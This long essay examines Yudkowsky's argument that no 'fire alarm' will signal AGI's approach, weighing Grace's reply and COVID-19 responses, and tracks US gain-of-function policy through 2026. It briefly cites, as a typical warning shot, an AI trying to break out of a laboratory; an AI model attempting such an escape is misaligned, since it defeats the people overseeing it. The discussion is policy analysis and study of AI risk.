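# COVID-19 and the Claim That There Is No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence

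## What the 2017 essay claims about alarms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and whether the world will notice in time that it is close. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued in an essay titled "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no event short of AGI itself will make it plain to everyone at once that it is time to act. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020 and the first reactions were slow and confused, writers on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, began to cite the pandemic as evidence that he was right. Others drew the opposite lesson from the strong reaction that eventually followed, and some denied that people can learn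 much about AI from a pandemic.

Yudkowsky was arguing against postponing work on AI safety, the effort to make sure that advanced AI does what people want and does no great harm. Some people who thought AGI was far off held that nobody could do useful safety work yet, so it should wait. They seldom said what it should wait for, but in practice their plan amounted to starting once some future development showed that AGI was near.

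Yudkowsky's simplest objection to waiting is an analogy he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who seriously meant to wait would have a timetable of what to do and when, but he knew of nobody who had argued convincingly for a particular signal and for how much time it would leave. The rest of the essay argues that no such signal will come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's ending, where Yudkowsky says readers can either act while the matter still feels uncertain or fail to act until it is too late to help much.

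### The smoke-filled room

The image comes from an experiment in social psychology. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire and then piped white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. In five of those groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it grew thick enough to make them cough.

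A group of three should be more likely to report the smoke than one person alone. If each member had a 75% chance of reporting it regardless of what the others did, about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.984) would produce at least one report. Only three of the eight groups (38%) did. The sample is small, but bad luck can't explain a gap that size, because if people acted independently, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent only about once in twenty million tries. For 38% of groups to produce a report, each person's chance of reporting would have to fall to roughly 15%, which is not far from the 10% among students who sat with actors.

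Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own worry and take the calm of others, who are doing the same, as evidence of safety. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a textbook chapter, places it at the first step of helping, when a person is still deciding whether anything is wrong. Yudkowsky's earlier post on the same experiment, *Bystander Apathy*, also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will go first. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a summary from a network that promotes reproducible research, gives diffusion as one of Latané and Darley's own two explanations. The 2017 essay leaves it out. This omission matters for AI because safety research, like reporting smoke, benefits everybody, whereas a person leaves a burning building for their own sake. Even if a signal freed people from embarrassment, each of them could still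 leave the work to someone else.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He observes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be a real fire. Yet people who hesitate over smoke get up and leave when the alarm rings. If they hesitated because they thought a fire unlikely, they should hesitate even more over the alarm. Yudkowsky concludes that people stay seated when they see smoke because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. He therefore uses "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable.

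Yudkowsky offers a way for people to test whether uncertainty about AGI is what stops them from acting. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels too unsure to act, can imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right policy at those odds. If acting would then feel easy, the odds were not the reason for the hesitation.

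A fire alarm differs from a warning shot, which is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, gives the typical example of a warning shot as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have since reached gold-medal level, but there was no such agreement.

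### Why the signs stay arguable

Yudkowsky supports his case partly with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work were even less likely to foresee it, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines on Hiroshima. Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges it by how hard the problem seems to them. A problem feels fifty years away to someone who can't see how to solve it, whether the solution is actually fifty years away or two.

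Two anecdotes, both about failed forecasts, are weak support for a general rule. Yudkowsky grants that people who said "decades" were sometimes right, but he argues that they could not tell from their own perspective whether they were.

He thought AI researchers were in the same position. He kept finding the same reasons for thinking AGI was distant in articles by the heads of AI laboratories: they could not see how to build it, their daily work was painfully hard, and current systems still seemed stupid. He argued that none of this can change in time to serve as an alarm. Researchers will see how to build AGI only when they are about to build it. Their work will always feel hard, because laboratories pay their best people to work on whatever is still hard. A system that no longer seems stupid in any respect may already be AGI.

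At one conference, after most of a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the *least* impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a long pause, he got two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas (a test of whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to). Within months, the best score on the schemas had risen from the 50s or 60s to about 70%. The prediction still held, but Yudkowsky was struck by the pause, because he thought people with a working model of progress over decades should have had two-year predictions ready.

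He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace, who later criticized the essay. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their answer was 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its estimate later, but a 77-year gap between answers to such similar questions is hard to reconcile with settled opinions.

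Milestones don't help much as alarms either. Some people once thought that beating the world chess champion would take real progress towards general intelligence. Then IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 with methods that carried over to little else, and the main lesson was that chess had been easier than it looked. This reflects a selection effect, since the first impressive tasks AI masters are the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top players at Go, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it as a sign of progress. But others could still reply that Go had also turned out to be easier than expected. Finding out whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI would require something like a thousand Earths to compare, and we have only one, so people can keep disagreeing about what the victory shows.

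Yudkowsky allowed that very late on, the signs might become so blatant that respectable people would start to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away. He also allowed that a public panic over some minor danger might break out at any time, set off by something like a film. These concessions make the prediction hard to refute, because a defender can always dismiss any agreement that forms as too late and any alarm that spreads as a coincidence.

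### Three claims that can come apart

The argument has three parts, and the pandemic bears on each of them differently.

- (A) No agreed sign of AGI will come in time.
- (B) Without such a sign, fear of looking foolish holds back action.
- (C) Institutions that fail now will also fail after a shock.

Yudkowsky calls claim C the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with a plain nine-digit number. He expects the country to keep this system even after thieves expose a hundred million of the numbers, because a country competent enough to respond well to the theft would not have set up such a system. A failure that gross is evidence of many faults, and one shock does not repair them all. He makes an exception for institutions that do nearly everything right and fail at one or two steps, since a shock may well be enough to correct them. The exception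 is sensible, but it means that a test of the law needs a judgement, made before the shock, of how badly the institution was failing. Otherwise, any institution that recovers can be said to have been sound to begin with.

B and C predict different responses to a loud public signal. The signal should get people moving if they stay in their seats mainly for fear of embarrassment, but it won't do much good if their institutions are thoroughly incompetent. If everyone sees the danger and knows that everyone else sees it, and the response is still poor, that would support C. It would also weaken B's case for the importance of alarms, because fear of looking foolish can't have been the main obstacle if removing it changed so little. A fast and competent response after a shared signal would support B and count against C. Anyone who cites the pandemic in support of the whole essay has to say which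 of these happened, and when. The writer Jacob Falkovich relied on B when he applied the smoke experiment to COVID-19 early in 2020.

Claim A is harder to assess using a pandemic, because it concerns the signs of a technology that nobody has built before. COVID-19 can show at most whether people came to agree on the evidence for a different danger that they already had considerable experience with.

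### Grace's reply

Well into the pandemic, Grace (2021) published *Beyond fire alarms*, a long reply to the essay, on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky had written and took no side on whether AGI would get a fire alarm. She disputed his account of how alarms work, even for fires.

People sometimes ignore fire alarms. Grace cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants who have company stay where they are even though an alarm rings as the smoke comes in. In another film, people who hear a fire alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, and move quickly once a warden in a vest gives the order. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, and witnesses recalled diners who wanted to finish their meals first. Most of this evidence is anecdotal.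 Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the first film, told Grace that the experiment was genuine but that his team had never written it up, and Grace was unsure how well the evidence supported the usual explanation of the Woolworths deaths. Still, even a few such cases seriously weaken the theory, because it relies on common knowledge, which is fragile. If I know that people sometimes sit through alarms, I can't be certain that you will think it normal for me to leave, and you can't be certain that I am certain.

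Grace guesses that fire alarms mostly tell people about a fire they had not noticed, for instance because they were asleep. Alarms also give a nervous person a reason to leave other than their own nerves. In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided that people must leave when the bell rings, and anyone who stays will have to argue with the staff. Whoever wrote that rule did so long beforehand and at a distance, where caution wasn't embarrassing. Institutions build fire alarms, whereas Yudkowsky looked for an AI alarm among the events that AI research might produce. Grace suggests choosing measurable AI benchmarks in advance and getting a respected authority to decide which precautions should follow when a system reaches them.

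She also thinks that concern usually grows gradually. In a possible fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each person who walks out makes leaving a little less embarrassing for the next. Her historical examples include the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, where a few scientists worried first and wider action followed, without a single moment that convinced everyone. She also includes COVID-19, where she saw that concern rose and fell in waves and varied hugely between individuals, and that there was perhaps never anything near universal agreement. She suggests that the worried people may eventually form a side. Shame then no longer simply discourages people from voicing the fear, because half the population is embarrassed to voice it and the other half is embarrassed not to. She thought this had happened with climate change and, to her surprise,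 with COVID-19.

The smoke experiment showed that groups and individuals behave differently, but Grace doubts that it showed which of them was wrong. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire have more evidence than one person does. People may be too easily alarmed when alone and calmer in company, and there was in fact no fire. It is also unclear whether fear of looking scared explains the difference. In a companion study, participants heard someone having a seizure in another room, and those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to help, even though nobody could see them. In the smoke study, students who had stayed put said they had decided it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Grace adds that she would find it about as hard to get up and leave if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window,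 although leaving for that reason would not make her look scared. She prefers a broader word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in any way by the presence of others.

The absence of a fire doesn't vindicate the groups, because they couldn't have known there was none and could easily have reported the smoke. Groups can pool their evidence only if people show what they think. If each person is hiding some worry, three calm faces are much weaker evidence than they seem. The seizure study is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky, because diffusion of responsibility can explain what people do when no one is looking and embarrassment in front of onlookers can't.

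None of this affects claim A, which Grace never disputed. Russell's point about the aliens also stands, and with it the essay's practical advice, because the case for starting early on a problem that may take decades does not depend on how fire alarms work. Claim B holds in a weaker form. Grace accepts that people are less cautious on average in company and should correct for this, but she expects it to delay action, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to prevent action almost entirely. She also rejects the step from "there will be no alarm" to "act now regardless", arguing that people should keep assessing the evidence while allowing for a bias towards calm.

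In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond fire alarms*, one reader answered that Yudkowsky could agree that most dangers come without an alarm. The reader argued that common knowledge is hard to create, and that the problem is that in most cases nobody has made the effort. The reply is fair, but it shifts the argument to C. If institutions could build the missing alarm, the argument depends on whether they are competent enough to build it beforehand and obey it when it rings, and Grace offers no direct argument that they are. In a footnote, she wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that coordinated action would come too late.

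## 2020: slow recognition, then sudden action

Chinese scientists identified a new coronavirus in early January 2020. Eleven weeks later, governments had ordered much of the world's population to stay home.

- 23 January: China sealed off the city of Wuhan.
- 30 January: The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency.
- 25 February: The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their country and possibly disrupt daily life severely.
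- 9 March: Italy, which had closed off some northern towns in late February, extended its lockdown to the whole country.
- 11 March: The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.
- 16 March: The UK government advised people to avoid non-essential contact.
- 23 March: The UK government ordered a lockdown.

Grace had argued that institutions can build alarms in advance, and the WHO had done so. Its January declaration was the strongest formal alarm it could raise, but most governments outside Asia did little about it for six weeks. The WHO then called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force, yet within two days the US had declared a national emergency and many American states were closing their schools.

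The delay of those weeks was harmful because the virus spread exponentially. *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020) put the doubling time of cases outside China at five days. At that rate, cases multiply by about 2.6 in one week and about 18 in three. They would have doubled four times, a 16-fold increase, in the twenty days between the CDC's warning and Britain's first advice to keep apart. Growth was faster by the time of the British lockdown. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) quotes an official estimate that cases were then doubling every three to four days, so one more week would have multiplied them by 3.4 to 5.

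### Britain's lost month

In November 2025, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, published her findings on government decisions. Her *Module 2 Report* called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They also had reason to know that their system for testing people and tracing contacts could not cope, but none of them drew up plans for a lockdown.

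The UK government was slow to recognise the danger partly out of ignorance. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, ministers had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department assured them that the country was well prepared. It was not clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought.

Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the way the Inquiry had presented the estimate, saying in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that a modelled figure should not be described as "established". The regulator had also learned from Ferguson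 that he had modelled moving the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. Connah replied for the Inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too strong a word, but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

Other critics went further. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reported that professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of passing off speculation as historical fact. A writer in UnHerd (2025) said the 48% figure was not credible, and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average.

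The 3% and the 48% measure different effects. The meta-analysis estimates what compulsion adds to advice, whereas Ferguson's estimate is for bringing the advice forward too. If cases double in a week, doing everything a week sooner roughly halves the wave, and British cases were doubling faster than that. A reduction of about half is therefore plausible if the whole response had come a week earlier, but the figure is weak evidence about the effect of the lockdown alone. It also covers only the first wave. The BBC pointed out that the Inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have lowered the UK's eventual toll of 227,000 deaths.

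Autumn 2020 is a better test of claim C, that institutions which fail before a shock will go on failing after it. By then, the four governments had far more tests, better data and months of warning about a second wave. In England, ministers imposed restrictions too weak to stop it. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed to do more, but it waited until 23 October. Ministers in Northern Ireland introduced four weeks of restrictions after hearing that they needed six. Hallett called the repetition "inexcusable". Scotland did better, with quick local measures that spared it a national lockdown that autumn. All four governments then let the more contagious Alpha variant reach critical levels before they acted. They eventually learned, and when the Delta variant appeared in spring 2021, they delayed reopening to give the vaccination programme time. Yudkowsky's law describes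 most of the first year well and the second year less well.

### Embarrassment or bad odds

Falkovich published his essay on 27 February. He thought many people could already see the danger but were waiting for permission to act. He recounted the smoke experiment and gave his readers permission to read up on the disease, buy a month's supplies and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He granted that exponential growth confuses people. If a patch of lily pads doubles every day and fills a lake on day 48, it covers only a sixteenth of the lake on day 44. But he thought the fear of looking weird mattered more, and that it was strong enough to make journalists miss the story of the decade and traders miss out on billions of dollars.

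This explanation fits traders less well, because they can sell shares without anyone watching and profit by being right when the crowd is wrong. Embarrassment should hold them back less than it holds back most people, yet US share prices reached record highs in mid-February. On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. According to Falkovich, most people who answered thought that markets should be panicking and weren't, but most of them then trusted the markets over their own judgement, which looks more like deference than embarrassment. Professional investors do answer to clients and can lose their jobs for being wrong alone, so the fear of standing out may still have played some part.

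In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, written that April, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander blamed the way people handle probabilities. On 20 February, a group of "superforecasters", chosen for their excellent records, had given only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later. There were more, but Alexander excused the forecasters because he thought the scale of the pandemic had been very hard to predict. He criticized people who heard "probably not" and treated it as "no". If journalists privately put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10%, he argued, the 10% should have been the headline. A 10% chance of 500,000 deaths is equivalent, on average, to 50,000 deaths, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience.

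Alexander had seen the same thing in a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning gave it a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it gave it 15%. Yet many of the forum users had paid to be frozen. His example of good practice was the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but urged people to prepare for one.

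The 10% is Alexander's guess at what journalists would have said if asked. The superforecasters' 3% isn't conclusive either, because it covered a single month. By 27 February, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were giving a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what odds of disaster people privately gave in February and what they did in private. If Falkovich is right, people who thought the danger was serious should have prepared in secret but held back in public, then acted openly once someone they respected went first, even if their odds hadn't changed. If Alexander is right, they should have been just as idle in private, and should have acted only once they thought disaster was more likely than not. Nobody seems to have collected this evidence systematically.

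According to the BBC's account of the Inquiry's findings, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. This is close to what Falkovich described, although Whitty and his colleagues also didn't know how widely the virus had spread. The missing lockdown plans favour Alexander's explanation. Ministers could have had civil servants draft a plan privately without looking foolish, but the four governments didn't, even though they had a worst-case scenario of 80% infected.

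### Whether LessWrong was early

Falkovich also called COVID-19 an exam for rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to reason better, and he clearly thought they were passing. The community gained a reputation for having seen the pandemic coming, and some people have cited this reputation as a reason to trust its warnings about AI.

The dates count against this story. In a Morning Consult poll of 24 to 26 January, 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in the US. Some North American shops sold out of face masks that month. On 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts thought a pandemic was likely. LessWrong users didn't start to sound really worried until the second half of February. On 25 February, when San Francisco declared an emergency and the CDC issued its warning, someone on the forum asked when a rationality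 training centre should cancel its workshops. The top answer was to wait until health officials had confirmed spread in the US and begun announcing measures such as school closures. The next day, Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine, a day before Falkovich did.

LessWrong user DirectedEvolution later went through the *New York Times* coverage week by week and concluded, in a review under Falkovich's post, that the essay was roughly in step with the newspaper. In the first week of February, though, only two of the paper's 85 articles on the virus contained what a reader needed to predict a pandemic, so picking them out took some skill. The reviewer also gave Falkovich credit for selling a tenth of his shares on 17 February, before most of the crash. Some individuals were clearly early. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave more than a 2% chance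 of over 50 million deaths within a year, in line with Metaculus forecasts at the time. But the forum as a whole did no better than an attentive newspaper reader.

The best evidence that the posts mattered comes from Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser. *Monastery and Throne*, by Falkovich and Speyer, reproduces a tweet in which Cummings thanked Falkovich for the essay. He said that it and a 2 March post by Alexander had helped him and others in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong".

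Cummings wrote this in March 2021, a year after the events and several months after leaving the government. He has a stake in the story, since he maintains that the official experts were completely wrong on most of the big questions, and Hallett found that he had helped to create a culture of fear and distrust in Downing Street. His account also fits awkwardly with the timing. Three weeks passed between Alexander's post and the lockdown, and on 14 March the BBC reported that more than 200 scientists were still publicly asking the government for tougher measures. Even if Cummings remembers it correctly, the tweet shows whom he was reading, and he may not have seen similar warnings that other people had published earlier.

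### The reaction that forecasters missed

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, written in mid-2020, LessWrong contributor Sammy Martin discussed what he and people like him had got wrong. They had correctly expected governments to respond slowly and incoherently, but he was surprised by how strongly governments and ordinary people reacted once the danger was close. He collected predictions that had failed to anticipate that reaction.

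- On 1 March, the LessWrong user Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die.
- On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson warned that governments which copied only a few surface features of China's policy shouldn't have high hopes. Two months later, New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their first waves with only some of China's measures.
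- Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown to the necessary degree. Compliance was higher than they expected.
- British government modellers predicted that London would run out of intensive-care beds. It did not.

The behavioural scientists' mistake did real harm, because Martin counts it among the reasons the UK locked down late.

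Some of these errors came from bad data rather than from underestimating people. Wei Dai's numbers imply that 5% to 20% of those infected would die, which reflects early data that greatly overstated how many patients would need hospital care. Martin estimates a death rate of about 2% when hospitals are overwhelmed, which would mean roughly 80 million deaths if half the world were infected. Martin acknowledged the bad data but pointed out that it can't explain wrong predictions about how many people would catch the virus or what governments would do.

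He called the missing factor the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel (roughly, "we who are about to die don't want to"). Governments and individuals react to immediate danger more strongly than he and others had expected, but they relax when it recedes and plan no better than before.

Martin's main evidence was the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. If nobody had changed their behaviour, R would have been 3 or 4. In the United States, which had no coordinated national response, it hovered around 1 for months. There was no obvious reason why a fixed amount of caution should bring R to exactly 1. Martin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both attributed this to feedback. When cases rise, people get frightened and stay at home, which pushes R below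 1. Cases then fall, people go out again, and R climbs back above 1. Five weeks after his essay, Martin added that the American figure had since swung above and below 1 in what looked like a complete cycle.

Government planning added to this. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and in Wuhan it fell to 0.4. After six rounds of infection, an R of 0.7 leaves about 12% of the original number of new cases, while an R of 1 leaves all of them. With feedback, deaths can also level off at a terrible number, because R is 1 whether a country has a steady hundred deaths a day or a steady thousand. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

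There is independent evidence that people acted before they had to. Simmons, writing in the *Spectator*, cited Google mobility data showing that Britons took their own precautions before the lockdown. *RSS Covid*, a set of slides on a University of Edinburgh website, reports that British deaths had peaked by 10 April, sooner than policymakers expected. Since deaths trail infections by about three weeks, infections had probably peaked by around 20 March, before the order to stay at home.

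Martin thought the effect works only if the danger unfolds slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and only if they can find out how bad things are and broadly agree about it. He didn't think it could replace preparation. He suspected that it is stronger for disease, which people remember and instinctively find disgusting, than for a technological danger without precedent. He thought the same reaction would have worked perfectly against a virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2, and would clearly have failed against one with an initial R of 8. By his figures, European lockdowns cut R to between 15% and 27% of its starting value. The same cut from 8 would leave an R of between 1.2 and 2.1, so the epidemic would have kept growing.

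A reader replied that the effect appeared only because staying at home protected the people who did it as well as everyone else. On this view, the rationalists were wrong to assume that other people wouldn't eventually reach the same selfish conclusion they had. Self-interest would also explain why governments did so little in January and February, when acting early would mostly have benefited other people. This is the most damaging reply to Martin, because it means we can learn little from the strength of the reaction in March 2020 about dangers that people can't escape by looking after themselves.

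The abrupt change in attitudes gives some support to Claim B, that fear of looking foolish holds back action. Martin thought that experts had muted their warnings for fear of causing panic, which produced a kind of pluralistic ignorance, and that this can end suddenly without any new information. Embarrassment may have delayed the change, but the new information in March was bad enough to explain most of it. Italian hospitals were filling up, and British officials had just learned that they had badly undercounted their cases.

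### Vaccines

Vaccine developers started long before the general alarm. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, and the first volunteer received the American company Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, the same day the British government first advised people to keep apart. On 2 December, the UK became the first country to approve a vaccine that had completed large-scale trials. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. Researchers could move this fast because they had spent years working on the underlying technology and on related coronaviruses, and because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

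Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that they saved about 2.5 million worldwide between 2020 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. Oliver Watson and colleagues had earlier estimated 14.4 million for the first year of vaccination alone. The estimates differ largely because they assume different numbers of people would otherwise have caught the virus and died. Even 1.4 million lives saved would make the vaccines one of the great successes of the pandemic.

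Yudkowsky's law predicts an institution's future from its general competence, but in Britain competence varied enormously from one task to the next. Hallett called the start of the British vaccination programme in December 2020 "a remarkable achievement". That same month, as the Alpha variant spread, the UK's four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas until infections became critical.

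## Whether the pandemic led to better precautions

In October 2022 Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, argued that a warning shot from AI probably wouldn't change governments' behaviour much. His evidence was how little they had done since the pandemic to prevent another one. Early in 2021 he had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, because he saw this as a practice run for AI. His main test was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. He argued as follows:

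1. The pandemic had cost tens of millions of lives and trillions of dollars, so governments had received about as loud a warning as they could get.
2. Gain-of-function research should be far easier to restrict than AI. Governments often pay for it themselves, and Soares thought its only defenders were half a dozen researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
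3. Governments had still done almost nothing. There was no global ban or equally useful agreement, and public money was still paying for dangerous experiments.
4. Anyone who expects governments to act well after an AI warning shot must therefore explain why they would manage the harder task after failing at the easier one.

If an accident with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic, COVID-19 showed how much harm such an accident might do. The argument holds whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute.

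Soares expected some people to reply that their advisers were too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this reply but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He compared counting on their future influence to planning on the assumption that your political party will one day become popular and win power.

### Replies to Soares

One reader thought Soares had assumed governments were rational and then declared them hopeless when they turned out not to be. The reader listed dangers that governments had met with sensible, or at least strong, action. Governments repaired computers that would have misread the year 2000 (the Y2K bug), reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set up programmes to track asteroids. The US also paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, under the Nunn-Lugar programme.

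These are good examples of foresight, but most of them provide little evidence about warning shots, because governments acted before a disaster happened. The exception is 11 September, and the reaction included invading Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Soares was asking whether a shock produces sound policy, which is harder to achieve than strong policy.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that Soares thought AGI was a harder problem than any governments had solved, including the ones on the list, not that governments always fail. Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear weapons, which came up in the same discussion, helps explain why. A few great powers could control those weapons partly because uranium is hard to get and bombs don't make anybody rich. AI would make its owners richer as it grew more powerful, until at some unknown point it became catastrophic. Bensinger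 argued that before relying on governments for a problem like that, people should want signs that they can get at least one government to do better than any government ever has. The pandemic was perhaps the last good chance to look for such signs, and in his view governments had not even matched their performance on Y2K.

This is a reasonable standard for someone deciding where to put their hopes, but it is a different test from Soares's. He asked how governments respond to a disaster, while Bensinger also asked how much a small movement can improve the response. If the movement barely tried, its failure is weak evidence about governments. Several readers suspected that it had barely tried, and one asked for a list of the campaigns and policy papers behind the "valiant effort" that Soares had mentioned. Another said that American activists normally allow six to ten years for a major reform,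 and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices. A participant in Britain concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

Another reader objected that governments can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, so a single failure is not overwhelming evidence. Britain's uneven record in December 2020 supports this. By the same reasoning, success with viruses wouldn't be much evidence that governments would handle AI well.

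### The American ban on gain-of-function research

One reader asked Soares whether new restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind. The year passed without any, though officials were already working on them. In the month Soares published his post, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a government advisory board had proposed reviewing research on a wider range of pathogens, including those that kill few of the people they infect but spread very easily.

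The White House issued new rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the change, although the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pushed for tighter control for more than a decade, gave the rules an A minus. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts called them the clearest rules in the world for this kind of science but complained that they covered only research funded by the US government.

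These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace them and to pause federally funded work that might count as dangerous. He promised a new policy within months, but the deadlines passed without one, as Reason (2025) noted that September. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for any study that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results. These include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. If a study could *potentially* produce such a result, an independent board must first check that it falls outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break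 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The ban has large gaps. According to the policy, only new legislation could stop all such research in the US. The policy also does not bind other countries. Institutions that take federal money must also oversee their privately funded work, but those that take none are only strongly encouraged to do so. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same funding gap in the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders.

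The government gave itself until 18 October to set up the review board and until 17 November to publish guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, said in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already paused would stay paused until the board and the guidance were in place. NIH has paused 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

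Scientists are divided. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, as saying that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

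Soares was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that the US would not restrict this research. The government restricted it less than four years after his post and about six and a half years after the outbreak, which is in line with the activists' usual timetable. The pandemic doesn't fully explain the decision, because the US had already paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017. Soares was right that opposition to restrictions was weak, though it included more than half a dozen researchers. The long delay is harder to excuse because the microbiologists' objections failed and no powerful industry opposed the restrictions.

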